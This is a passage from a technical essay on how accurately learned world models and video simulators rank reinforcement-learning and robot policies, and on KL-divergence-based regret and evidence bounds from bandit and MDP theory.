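With $c=0$, this is the sum of two absolute errors, which is 94.5 for the gaits. Setting $c$ to 0.473, halfway between the two residuals, gives 4.97, which is the exact answer. The last term is zero for any constant $c$ because both occupancies sum to one.

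When $c$ varies from place to place, the last term can be large. The faulty wall in the maze is equally wrong for every policy, but only the bad route touches it, so the error doesn't cancel. Ariq and Ahmad bound this term by the range of $c$ times the total variation distance between the two occupancies. They therefore expect rankings to be most reliable for policies that visit the same places, such as successive checkpoints of one training run, and least reliable for policies from different algorithms or policies optimised inside the model.

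Cancellation doesn't raise $K$, because $K$ is based on the most damaging errors. Ordinary training doesn't specifically produce such errors, so a trained model can have an error much larger than $K$ and still rank two policies correctly.

### A tiny error that matters and a huge one that doesn't

Zhu and colleagues construct both extremes. In the first, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability $0.5-\varepsilon/2$, but the model gives the second a probability of $0.5+\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49 and the model's are 0.50 and 0.51, so a divergence of 0.0008 nats is enough to reverse the ranking. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would make the divergence as small as we like, but it would also shrink the loss from choosing the action the model ranks first, which is one percentage point of success in this example.

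In the second construction, the next state records two things, such as whether a robot reached its goal and the colour of the floor. One action reaches the goal with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.75, and the model has both probabilities right. But the floor is always white in reality and always black in the model. The model therefore never produces a next state that could really occur, so the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The reward depends only on the goal, so the model still gives every policy exactly the right value.

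A single model can also rank one pair of actions correctly and another pair wrongly, so whether it is accurate enough depends on which actions are being compared. In a third example from the same paper, three actions succeed with probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.75, while the model predicts 0.25, 0.30 and 0.75. The model correctly ranks the third action far above the first, but wrongly ranks the second above the first.

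The model with the black floor is value equivalent to the real environment. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) defines a model as proper value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every starting state. If this holds for all deterministic policies, planning in the model finds an optimal policy, however badly the model predicts everything else.

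A one-step version is easier to train for. For each function in a chosen set of functions of the state, the model must correctly predict the expected reward plus the discounted average of that function at the next state. If the set includes the policies' value functions and each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, no policy's value is off by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If every policy's value is within $\delta$ of the truth, the policy that looks best in the model is at most $2\delta$ worse than the optimal one.

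A small network may not be able to match many functions at once. Grimm and colleagues found cases where an agent did better by matching a few functions accurately than by matching more of them loosely.

Ranking is less demanding than value equivalence, since the simulator that halves both gaits' values still puts them in the right order.

### Any remaining error misorders something

A model can be value equivalent for one reward and not for another. If the robot is instead rewarded for finding white floors, the model with the black floor is useless. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for digital twins, which are simulators of a particular real system such as a patient or a power plant. If a digital twin has any KL divergence left on its training data, it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order for some reward.

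The proof uses an event whose probability at some state and action differs between the model and reality. Such an event must exist if the divergence is positive. With the fair coin and the model that gives heads a probability of 0.6, suppose one policy bets on heads and earns 1 if it wins, while the other takes a sure payment of 0.55. The sure payment is better because the bet is really worth 0.50, but the model ranks the bet higher because the bet's value in the model is 0.60. Any sure payment between 0.50 and 0.60 would give the same wrong ranking.

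This result is limited because the proof designs the reward around the error, and that reward may not be one anyone cares about. If the error is small, the misordered policies are also nearly tied, because their value gap is less than the difference between the two probabilities, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality. For a fixed reward and two policies with a clear gap in value, $K$ can still be well above zero.

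A second theorem is more relevant in practice. Suppose the model class includes a model that is closer to the truth about that event than the model with the lowest log loss. Then there is a reward and a pair of policies that the closer model ranks correctly and the lowest-loss model doesn't. Minimising log loss can therefore select the wrong model for ranking policies.

Amad and van der Schaar give an example in which the true system moves by $a-a^3$, plus noise, when the action is $a$, but the model can only fit a straight line, $\beta a$. The data contain actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, where the cubic term dominates, so the best-fitting slope is −0.35. The candidate policies always choose −0.58, 0 or 0.58, and the reward is the position. In that narrower range the true system moves in the direction of the action, so 0.58 is best, but the fitted line ranks the three policies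 in reverse order. A line with a positive slope would fit the data worse but rank the policies correctly.

Their remedy is to train for the ranking directly. For each pair of candidate policies, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be an estimate of the true value gap and $\widehat\Delta_{ij}$ the gap in the simulator. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}}=1-\text{average over pairs of}\;\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\Big)\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\widehat\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\Big).$$

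The product is positive when the two gaps have the same sign and negative when they don't. Near ties have little influence because $\tanh$ is close to zero for small gaps, and $\alpha$ sets how small a gap must be to count as a near tie. The full training loss is a weighted average of this ranking term and the ordinary prediction loss. In the main experiments, the ranking term has a weight of 0.1.

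Nobody knows the true gaps in advance, so the method estimates them with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a policy's value from recorded transitions without building a simulator. The method also saves computation by running the simulator for only a few steps and using the fitted values in place of the remaining steps.

The main test used six simulated control tasks, five kinds of neural network and six policies per task, all checkpoints from one training run. The table shows the results and those from a simulated cancer treatment problem with five treatment plans. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that scores highest in the simulator. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

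| Test | Training loss | Regret | Spearman | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six control tasks | Prediction only | 4.08 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Six control tasks | With ranking | 1.88 | 0.66 | 1.41 |
| Cancer, five plans | Prediction only | 59.56 | 0.10 | 0.329 |
| Cancer, five plans | With ranking | 26.96 | 0.64 | 0.334 |
| Cancer, 11 new policies | Prediction only | 95.88 | 0.40 | |
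| Cancer, 11 new policies | With ranking | 49.27 | 0.50 | |

On the control tasks, a model that predicts 17% worse has less than half the regret, but I'm cautious about the size of the gain.

The candidate policies themselves generated the recordings, so the data already contained most of the information needed to rank them. Fitted Q-evaluation alone did about as well as the new simulators on several tasks, and better on the hardest one, a four-legged "ant", where it picked the best policy every time. Someone who wants only a ranking could use it without training a simulator. But people can inspect a simulator's runs, which matters to a doctor choosing a treatment. The 11 new cancer policies were the harder test, and the correlation for them rose only from 0.40 to 0.50.

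### Forty-five policies on two tasks

Ariq and Ahmad measured cancellation directly on two simulated locomotion tasks, a running cheetah and a walking biped. For each task, they trained policies with three algorithms and three random seeds and kept five checkpoints from each run, for a total of 45 policies. The world model was an ensemble of five networks fitted to 500,000 transitions. They ran each policy 128 times in the model and 50 times in the environment, for 500 steps each time.

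The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. This measure is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so with 990 pairs and no ties, about 19 pairs were misordered for the cheetah and 99 for the walker.

The rankings held up for different reasons in the two tasks. The cheetah model's values were nearly right, with real returns ranging from 40.1 to 115.5 and modelled returns from 40.7 to 111.8. The walker model underestimated the best policy by at least 34.5, since that policy's real return was 171.0 and no policy scored above 136.5 in the model. The walker ranking still held up because the errors were largely shared across policies, so they mostly cancelled when policies were compared. For two checkpoints of the same run, the error in the gap between their returns was only 0.106 times the sum of their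 absolute errors, compared with 0.674 for the cheetah.

The prediction about related policies held for the walker, where the model misordered 4.4% of policy pairs from the same run and 19.1% of pairs from different seeds. It failed for the cheetah, where errors cancelled slightly less within a run than across seeds. How closely two policies are related therefore doesn't reliably predict whether their errors will cancel.

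Ariq and Ahmad also hoped that shared errors would make real tests more informative. If the model is wrong in the same way about two policies that start from the same state, a few paired real runs should measure the model's error in the gap between them with little noise. But the correlation between the two policies' errors on paired runs averaged only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker, and pairing changed the standard deviation by less than 3%. The two policies soon reach different states, so they meet different model errors over 500 steps. Their errors cancel on average over many runs, even though they don't match in individual runs.

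In a last test, ten policies per task received 500 more training steps inside the frozen model. The reversal rates were 0.30 for the cheetah and 0.20 for the walker. On average, both the score in the model and the real return fell, but the score fell by much less, 4.56 against 22.43 for the cheetah. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a policy learns to exploit the model, so that its score rises while its real performance falls. One cheetah policy lost more than half its real return, from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the model barely changed, from 371.6 to 372.9.

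### Better predictions without better plans

A planner also ranks action sequences, since it compares many and picks the best. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) gave the same planner four different world models for a robot crossing a room with 12 obstacles, four of them moving. The robot senses distances with a laser scanner and can't observe how the obstacles will move.

| World model | Squared prediction error, 10 steps ahead | Average reward | Collisions |
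|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model with an internal code | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula plus learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Learned network only | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The recurrent model had half the plain network's error, but the planner did about equally well with either. The ensemble predicted better than the plain network but caused far more collisions. Increasing the training data from 25 to 400 recorded runs cut the plain network's error from 3.42 to 1.01, but the average reward only moved from −2.27 to −2.13. On a pendulum with hidden damping, two models whose errors differed by a factor of eight gave rewards of −187.4 and −189.7.

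Wang's test for "about equally well" could miss a moderate difference, because it counts two models as equivalent if their rewards differ by less than 1, which is about a quarter of the typical range. Wang also measures prediction error as squared error, and a model with a low squared error may still have a large KL divergence. Wang limits the finding to tasks with hidden variables and sharp penalties such as collisions, and notes that lower prediction error does accompany better planning in smooth, fully observed tasks.

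### Video models that rank robot policies

Most of the evidence on ranking now comes from video world models, which generate what a robot's cameras would see after each action. A second model, usually a commercial vision-language model, then classifies the generated video as a success or failure. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists what earlier studies of world models measured, and some report only video quality or the success of the final policy.

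*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested OpenVLA, a policy that follows written instructions, with three increasing levels of random noise added to its actions. The three versions succeeded 9%, 6% and 0% of the time in LIBERO, a hand-built simulator that stood in for reality, and 50%, 28% and 12% of the time in the world model. The world model's success rates were far too high, but the order of the three versions was correct.

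The world model made the opposite error on the original policy, whose runs were part of the training data. In LIBERO, that policy succeeded on 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of attempts in four groups of tasks, but in the world model it succeeded on only 69%, 56%, 28% and 16%. If the four groups count equally, it averaged 67% in LIBERO and 42% in the model. The least noisy of the three altered versions succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the model, so the model seems to rank it above the original. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and the difference between 42% and 50% is within the margin of error, but two policies with a true gap of 58 points should never have scored that close together. The model underrates familiar behaviour and overrates unfamiliar behaviour, so the two errors add up when the policies are compared.

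*WorldGym* (2026), the published version of this work, still describes realistic object interaction as a challenge. A summary of *WorldGym* reports a correlation of 0.78 with success rates on real robots.

That figure is a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. It can be high even if the predicted success rates don't match the real ones, as *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) points out. Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the size of the error is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV is the average, over all the policies, of each policy's largest error. It is zero when the ranking is perfect.

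In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. For four policies on three tasks, the average Pearson correlation was 0.942 and the MMRV was 0.044. A hand-built simulator of the same robot and tasks did worse, at 0.411 and 0.261. But their video model receives the policy network's internal representation of the robot's actions rather than the actions themselves, and this representation may differ recognisably from one policy to another. The model could therefore have learned which policies tend to succeed without learning what their actions do, and might then fail on a new policy.

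Results in 2026 have been stronger. *RoboWorld* compared its scores with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-world trials. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, an abstract with the same method and results, reports 4,188 simulated runs. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used six policies from the same leaderboard and 90 real sessions for each. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) used hand-built simulators as the reference.

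| Study | Policies | Reference | Pearson | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Real robot, 3 tasks | 0.942 | MMRV 0.044 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Real-world leaderboard | 0.989 | Spearman 0.970 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 540 real sessions | 0.983 | MMRV 0.002 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | 2,400 runs in LIBERO | 0.99 | Spearman 1.00 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 | 240 runs in RoboTwin | | Spearman 0.937 |

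In *PrimeSim* and *RoboWorld*, the policy reacts to the generated images, so an early error can change everything that follows. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue*, the world model receives a complete sequence of actions and predicts the outcome. The policy never has to respond to a faulty image, which removes one way for errors to compound. *DreamTrue*'s correlation is calculated across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, so it doesn't directly measure how well the world model ranks the four policies.

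Several papers report that simulators show weak policies succeeding when they would actually fail. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* often showed the robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. Its success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average and were mostly too high, most clearly for policies that rarely succeeded. Further training on what different actions would have done cut the average error to 7.1 points. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on a robot's undirected play, which includes many failures and awkward contacts, and reached a correlation of 0.877 with real success rates. Models it was compared with hallucinated successes, as the *DreamTrue* baseline did.

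### What a high correlation hides

*PrimeSim* also tested a rival video model, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.91. The three strongest policies succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in LIBERO, but the model's estimates were 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points too low, at 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. The best policy therefore ranked last of the three. Choosing among them by the model's estimates would select the 82% policy, a loss of only 3 points.

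A learned simulator can misrank policies whose real success rates differ substantially. On the block-hitting task, one of three in *WorldEval*, the Pearson correlation was 0.887 and the MMRV was 0.133. If the simulator put only one pair of the four policies in the wrong order, their real success rates must have differed by about 27 percentage points. If it misordered several pairs, the success rates in at least one of those pairs differed by 13 points or more.

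Correlations also depend on which policies a study includes. Suppose a simulator's success rates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about 0.97. If the policies are more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it will be about 0.51. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* had success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%. A developer might be choosing between two checkpoints whose real success rates differ by only 3 points. The simulator in this example would rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time, even if its correlation across a more varied group was 0.97.

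Pooling results across tasks can raise the correlation too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares simulated and real success rates for three policies on 17 tasks, separately for each policy and over all 51 policy-task pairs. A simulator that reproduces which tasks are hard could do well on either measure and still rank the three policies wrongly.

With few policies, a good ranking may be luck. A random ordering of four policies has a 1 in 24 chance, about 4%, of being correct. The real results are also noisy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) ran each of three policies only five times per task on the real robot. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points over five trials and 11 over the 20 that *PlayWorld* used, so some of the apparent disagreement between simulator and reality may come from noise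 in the real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studies the reliability of the simulators using seven world models, eight tasks and over 324,000 runs, and finds that it depends on the training data, how the model represents actions and how much memory it has.

The model that judges success can also be wrong. GPT-4o, the judge that Quevedo and colleagues used, recognised 95% of successes in LIBERO videos but only 81% in one set of real-robot videos. Its mistakes are part of the reward error in the formula for the value gap. Missing the same number of successes for every policy doesn't change the ranking, but counting the simulator's invented successes as real favours the policies that cause them, which tend to be the weak ones.

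These results also apply only to the kinds of policies the studies tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator that correctly ranks the policies it was tuned for may still misrank one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits the simulator's errors. The noisy OpenVLA policies and the cheetah that collapsed unnoticed suggest the same.

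None of these studies measures $K$. They compare rankings, and any prediction error they report is usually a squared error or a measure of image quality. So when a simulator ranks eight policies perfectly, we can't tell whether its error was too small to reverse any pair or whether larger errors happened to cancel. Errors that cancelled for those eight may not cancel for a ninth, so the simulator could misrank it unless the error is below $K$ for each new comparison.

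## How much evidence rules out a confusing model

If a simulator might misrank the next policy, the obvious remedy is to collect more data. The amount needed depends on $K$, a quantity from the study of agents that learn as they act. Such an agent must try options that may be bad, and it loses reward when they are. Its regret is the total reward the optimal policy would earn in $T$ steps minus what the agent earns on average. $T$ counts all the steps spent learning, possibly over many runs. (The ranking experiments above used "regret" for the loss from one wrong choice.) The smallest possible regret depends on how hard it is to rule out the nearest model in which the agent's preferred policy is wrong.

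### Why a good learner needs log T nats

Suppose an agent chooses between two options at every step. Option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know this. Each try of B loses 0.1 on average compared with A. An agent that always picked A would have no regret here, but it would have high regret in a world where B is better. The theory excludes such lucky guesses by considering only consistent learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ in every environment of a given class.

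Let $P$ be the true environment and $P'$ an alternative in which A still succeeds with probability 0.6 but B succeeds with probability 0.61. The proof uses a change of measure to compare the same learner in both environments. Boone and Maillard give a short version.

Let $L$ be the log-likelihood ratio of everything the learner has seen, the log of its probability under $P$ minus the log of its probability under $P'$. The learner's own choices cancel, as a policy's did earlier, and by the chain rule the average of $L$ in the true environment is

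$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}_P[N_T(s,a)]\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $N_T(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner tries action $a$ in state $s$. This is the evidence against $P'$, in nats. If rewards are unknown too, each pair's term also includes the KL divergence between the reward distributions. In the example, only tries of B contribute.

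Now take any positive quantity $U$ that depends only on what the learner has seen. Its average under $P'$ is at least its average under $P$ with each history reweighted by $e^{-L}$. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_P[\log U]-\log\mathbb{E}_{P'}[U].$$

Let $U$ be one plus the number of times the learner picks A. In the true environment, a consistent learner picks A nearly always, so the first term is close to $\log T$. In the alternative, A is the wrong choice, so the average of $U$ grows more slowly than any power of $T$, and the second term is negligible compared with $\log T$. The learner must therefore gather about $\log T$ nats of evidence against $P'$. Boone and Maillard prove the same for every alternative in which no truly optimal policy is optimal, as long as the alternative allows every outcome that can occur in the true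 environment.

If the learner settled on A after gathering only $L$ nats of evidence against $P'$, and $P'$ were the true model, it would be misled with probability roughly $e^{-L}$ and would then lose an amount proportional to $T$. Keeping the average loss small requires $e^{-L}$ to be around $1/T$, so $L$ must be about $\ln T$, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 steps.

### From nats to tries

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved the original result for choices like this one. Their paper describes a gambler who chooses which arm to pull on an imagined slot machine with several arms, but suggests clinical trials as a worthier use, with treatments in place of arms. When only the worse option can be misjudged, each try of it supplies $\mathrm{KL}(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{alternative})$ nats. The alternative that is hardest to rule out barely makes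 B the better option, so each try supplies about $K$ nats against it, and the number of tries must be at least about

$$\frac{\log T}{K}.$$

For A and B, $K$ is the 0.0204 nats found earlier, so a learner with 10,000 steps has to try B about 450 times and loses about 45 successes. With a million steps, it has to try B about 680 times. The table gives the figures for 10,000 steps, along with those for a pair with closer success rates and for the simplified wall, where the safe route yields 0.9 and the shortcut almost never works.

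| Better option | Worse option | $K$ (nats per try) | Tries of the worse option | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with probability 0.6 | Succeeds with probability 0.5 | 0.0204 | 451 | 45 |
| Succeeds with probability 0.6 | Succeeds with probability 0.55 | 0.0051 | 1,790 | 89 |
| Always pays 0.9 | Pays 1 with probability 0.001 | 2.29 | 4 | 3.6 |

Halving the gap between the options roughly quadruples the number of tries. Each try loses half as much, so the total loss doubles.

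The calculation doesn't include errors about A. After about 9,550 tries of A, the learner has 192 nats of evidence against A having a success rate of 0.5, and it lost nothing by gathering that evidence.

Besides bounding the average number of tries, Lai and Robbins proved that the probability that a consistent learner makes appreciably fewer than $\log T/K$ tries goes to zero as $T$ grows. They also built learners that match the bound. Their rule keeps track of a leader, the option with the highest estimated mean among those tried often enough, and regularly checks the other options. It tries one of them again only if the upper end of that option's confidence range reaches the leader's estimate. But the formula is exact only in the limit, and a good learner's regret can stay well below it over any horizon that is practical to simulate.

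### A small K means more data

To avoid linear regret, meaning regret that grows in proportion to $T$, an algorithm must accumulate $\log T$ nats of evidence against the nearest confusing model. Each try or run supplies $K$ nats, so a model with a low $K$ needs more data, as Radji and Maillard say. But they also write that algorithms must accumulate at least $K$ nats, which is a slip, because a small $K$ would then require little evidence. They state the bandit bound correctly, with $K$ in the denominator, in their paper on linear control.

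Their choice of weights also changes what $K$ means for a learner. The weights count the optimal policy's visits, and a good learner follows that policy most of the time. If each run of the policy supplies 0.01 nats of evidence against a confusing model, 1,000 runs supply 10 nats with no loss of reward. A learner has to lose reward only to rule out models whose divergence is zero with these weights, because acting optimally provides no evidence against them. So even a corrected reading of their $K$ doesn't measure how much reward a learner loses by exploring.

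Sometimes the aim is to identify the best policy, and the reward earned along the way doesn't matter. *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives the corresponding bound for a small error probability $\delta$. The number of samples must be at least about

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)}{K},$$

where the weights in $K$ are each state-action pair's share of the samples. The numerator is close to $\log(1/\delta)$. For $\delta=0.001$ it is 6.9 nats. If the samples are split evenly between options A and B, $K$ is 0.0051 nats and the bound is about 1,360 samples. If nine-tenths of them go to A, $K$ falls to 0.0018 nats and the bound rises to about 3,760. A learner that is trying to earn reward puts an even larger share into A, which is a slow way to become certain but a cheap one.

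### When every policy reaches every state

Burnetas and Katehakis (1997), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the theory to environments with finitely many states, assuming that every policy eventually reaches every state. This would be true of a maze with floors so slippery that the robot ended up everywhere whatever it tried to do. Performance in this theory is the average reward per step over unlimited time, without discounting or restarts.

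Under this assumption, a good learner visits every state while nearly always taking the optimal actions, so it learns what those actions do everywhere. A confusing model can therefore differ from the true model only in what the other actions do. The optimal policy earns the same in both models, and each state has the same value under it. If that policy is not optimal in the confusing model, then in some state a different action must look better than the policy's own, given those values. Changing the outcomes of that one action is enough to create a confusing model.

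Each suboptimal action then has its own cost $K(s,a)$, the smallest divergence that makes it look as good as the optimal action in the same state. This is the problem with one doubtful transition that Honda and Takemura's formula solves. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the reward lost by taking the action once and acting optimally afterwards. The regret is then at least about

$$\log T\sum_{s,a}\frac{\Delta(s,a)}{K(s,a)},$$

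with the sum over suboptimal actions. Suppose an action leads to a good state half the time and to a bad one otherwise, and would have to reach the good one 60% of the time to be worth taking. In 10,000 steps the learner must try it about 450 times, just like option B.

Burnetas and Katehakis also found learners that achieve the best possible rate by estimating how good each action is, inflating the estimate, and taking the action with the highest inflated estimate. Boone and Maillard later showed that the formula holds even if only one optimal policy keeps visiting every state.

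### When the learner has to go out of its way

In an ordinary maze, the optimal policy stays on its route and never visits most other states. Boone and Maillard's bound covers such environments as long as they are communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. A robot's environment meets this condition if the robot can always drive back to where it was, but not if it can fall down a stairwell and never get out.

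They illustrate the problem with two circles of five states each. Going around the inner circle earns 2 per step on average, and going around the outer one earns 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 on every reward. In an alternative environment, the inner circle is the same but the outer one earns 2.1. An agent that only goes around the inner circle can never tell the two environments apart.

If every reward on the outer circle is 1.1 higher in the alternative model, each step there gives $1.1^2/2$, or 0.605, nats of evidence against that model. In 10,000 steps of learning, a consistent learner has to spend about 15 steps, or three laps, on the outer circle to rule it out. An alternative that makes the outer circle only just better than the inner one gives 0.5 nats per step and takes nearly four laps to rule out.

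Boone and Maillard define the confusing set as all models in the class that meet three conditions. First, the model matches the truth at every optimal pair, meaning a state-action pair that some optimal policy keeps returning to. Second, none of the truly optimal policies is optimal in the model. Third, the model gives positive probability to every outcome that can really occur, since otherwise a single observation could rule it out. The set can leave out models that differ from the truth at optimal pairs because, as Boone and Maillard prove under a mild condition on the class, a consistent learner visits each optimal pair so often that the evidence against those models grows faster than $\log T$.

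The learner then needs a plan for the remaining pairs. An exploration measure $\mu$ assigns each pair a number, and the learner tries that pair about $\mu(s,a)\log T$ times. The lowest achievable regret is about $C_{\text{reg}}\log T$, where

$$C_{\text{reg}}=\inf_{\mu}\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\;:\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(P\,\|\,P')\ge1\ \text{ for every confusing } P'\Big\}.$$

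$\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}$ is the sum of the next-state and reward divergences. The constraint requires $K$, with weights $\mu$ and the true dynamics as the reference, to be at least 1 for this set of alternatives. Multiplying this bound by $\log T$ gives the required evidence. The formula minimizes the lost reward over all plans that gather enough evidence.

The measure must also satisfy a navigation constraint, because a robot can't leave a state more often than it enters it:

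$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}\mu(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

In a two-state example, a robot in state 1 can stay, which earns a success with probability 2/3, or move to state 2, which earns one with probability 1/3. In state 2, it can only move back, which earns a success with probability 2/3. A round trip earns one success on average, while staying for two steps earns 4/3, so each round trip loses 1/3 of a success on average.

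Each trip tests both moves once. In the nearest confusing model, both moves have higher success rates, about 0.54 and 0.80, which makes a trip as good as staying. Each trip gives 0.130 nats of evidence against that model, so the robot needs about $7.7\log T$ trips to rule it out and loses $2.6\log T$ in the process.

Without the navigation constraint, the robot could test the return move repeatedly without losing reward, since that move earns as much as staying. It would soon learn the return move's success rate, so a confusing model would have to raise the outward move's success rate alone, from 1/3 to 2/3. Each outward move would provide 0.231 nats of evidence against this model, and the predicted loss would be $1.4\log T$. Over 10,000 steps, the robot would lose about 13 successes, compared with 24 when it has to make the whole trip.

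Travel doesn't always add to the bound. If a gambler pays a fee to switch between slot machines, the fee disappears from $C_{\text{reg}}$, because the gambler can make many tries after each switch. In the two-state example, though, the robot has to go back after every outward move, so it can't make many tries per trip.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, built an algorithm that reaches the lower bound to leading order. Its regret is $C_{\text{reg}}\log T$ plus terms that grow more slowly, in every communicating environment and under mild conditions on the class of models. The algorithm explores whenever the evidence against the nearest confusing model is below a threshold slightly above $\log T$ nats. Otherwise it acts optimally by its current estimates, apart from occasional visits to optimal parts of the environment that it has neglected.

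The main difficulty was that $C_{\text{reg}}$ can jump when the model changes slightly. In one of Boone's two-state examples, the constant is about 1.1 when certain actions are exactly tied at a success rate of 0.5, but about 50 if the rate for some of them falls to 0.49. A learner can't tell these cases apart without a great deal of data, so it can't plug its estimated model into the formula. Boone's algorithm instead treats nearly optimal actions as optimal until it has enough data to rule that out. This makes it easier to move between states, and loses little reward because the actions are nearly as good. The algorithm still has to find confusing models repeatedly, which is an NP-complete problem in general.

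### Evidence from a fixed data set

Someone who has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more needs to know the chance that the recordings lead to the wrong ranking of policies. Sanov's theorem, a standard result in probability, describes how fast this chance falls as the amount of data grows.

Suppose the recordings contain $n(s,a)$ outcomes for each pair, with the numbers fixed in advance, and the learned model $\widehat P$ simply uses the observed frequencies. The chance that it ranks the suboptimal policy at least as high as the optimal one is then roughly

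$$\exp\Big(-\min_{\widehat P:\;V^{\pi_{\text{sub}}}(\widehat P)\ge V^{\pi^*}(\widehat P)}\ \sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\widehat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big).$$

This has the same form as $K$ with the true dynamics as the reference, except that the learned model now comes first in the divergence. It comes first because the true dynamics generate the data. An outcome that is impossible in reality can't appear in the recordings, so a model that gives it positive probability has no chance of arising from them, and KL(learned‖true) is infinite for such a model.

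For options A and B, the order hardly matters. With the same number of tries of each, the exponent is 0.01015 nats per pair of tries, compared with 0.01012 in the other order. After 500 tries of each, the formula puts the chance of a wrong ranking or a tie at 0.006, while the actual chance is about 0.0008. Sanov's theorem gives the rate of decline accurately, but the probability itself less accurately. When the data set is large, another 100 tries of each option cut the chance to a little over a third of its previous value.

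For the simplified wall, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters much more. The robot's true probability of getting through is 0.001, but the observed frequencies rank the shortcut first only if the robot gets through in at least 90% of the recorded attempts. The probability of this falls exponentially at a rate of 5.89 nats per attempt, whereas the reverse order would give 2.29. With ten attempts, at least nine would have to succeed, and the chance of that is about $10^{-26}$.

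A confusing model is far harder to rule out when accidents are rare. Suppose a risky route earns 1 more than the safe one, except that one attempt in 1,000 destroys the robot and loses 2,000. On average, the risky route is worse by 1. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded attempts contain no accident, and a model fitted to such data would rank the risky route higher. Even with 10,000 attempts, there is about a 7% chance of five accidents or fewer, which would give the wrong ranking or a tie. The rate is only 0.00015 nats per attempt, so the formula gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 after about 60,000 attempts.

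Sanov's theorem also gives a meaning to $K$ when the learned model is the reference. As Boone notes, the same kind of sum describes how likely an alternative environment $P'$ would be to produce data that resemble a given model. If $P'$ were the truth, the chance of recordings that look like $\widehat P$ would be roughly

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\widehat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big).$$

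The smallest value of the sum among all $P'$ that reverse the ranking is $K$, with the learned model as the reference and the recorded counts as weights. If this $K$ is 9.2 nats, even the $P'$ that best fits the data would produce such data only about once in 10,000 times. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but the probability that the ranking is right also depends on how plausible those environments were before the data were collected.

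The argument works only if the model's predictions come from the recordings. The faulty maze simulator gave the robot a 90% chance of passing through the wall, and its $K$ was 0.22 nats for one attempt. If nine out of ten recorded attempts had got through, the evidence would be 2.2 nats, and an environment with the opposite ranking would have at most an 11% chance of producing data at least that favourable to the bad route. But a neural network can also predict 90% by generalising from other parts of the maze, and if there are no recorded attempts at that wall, the evidence is zero however confident the network is.

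## Computing the smallest reversing error

How strongly a data set supports a ranking depends on $K$, so using these results requires computing it. A little algebra is enough for two coins or a single doubtful wall, but in a larger model the search covers every transition at once. The set of confusing models may not be convex, so a search can stop at a model that is closer to the reference than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

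### Packing a knapsack with model errors

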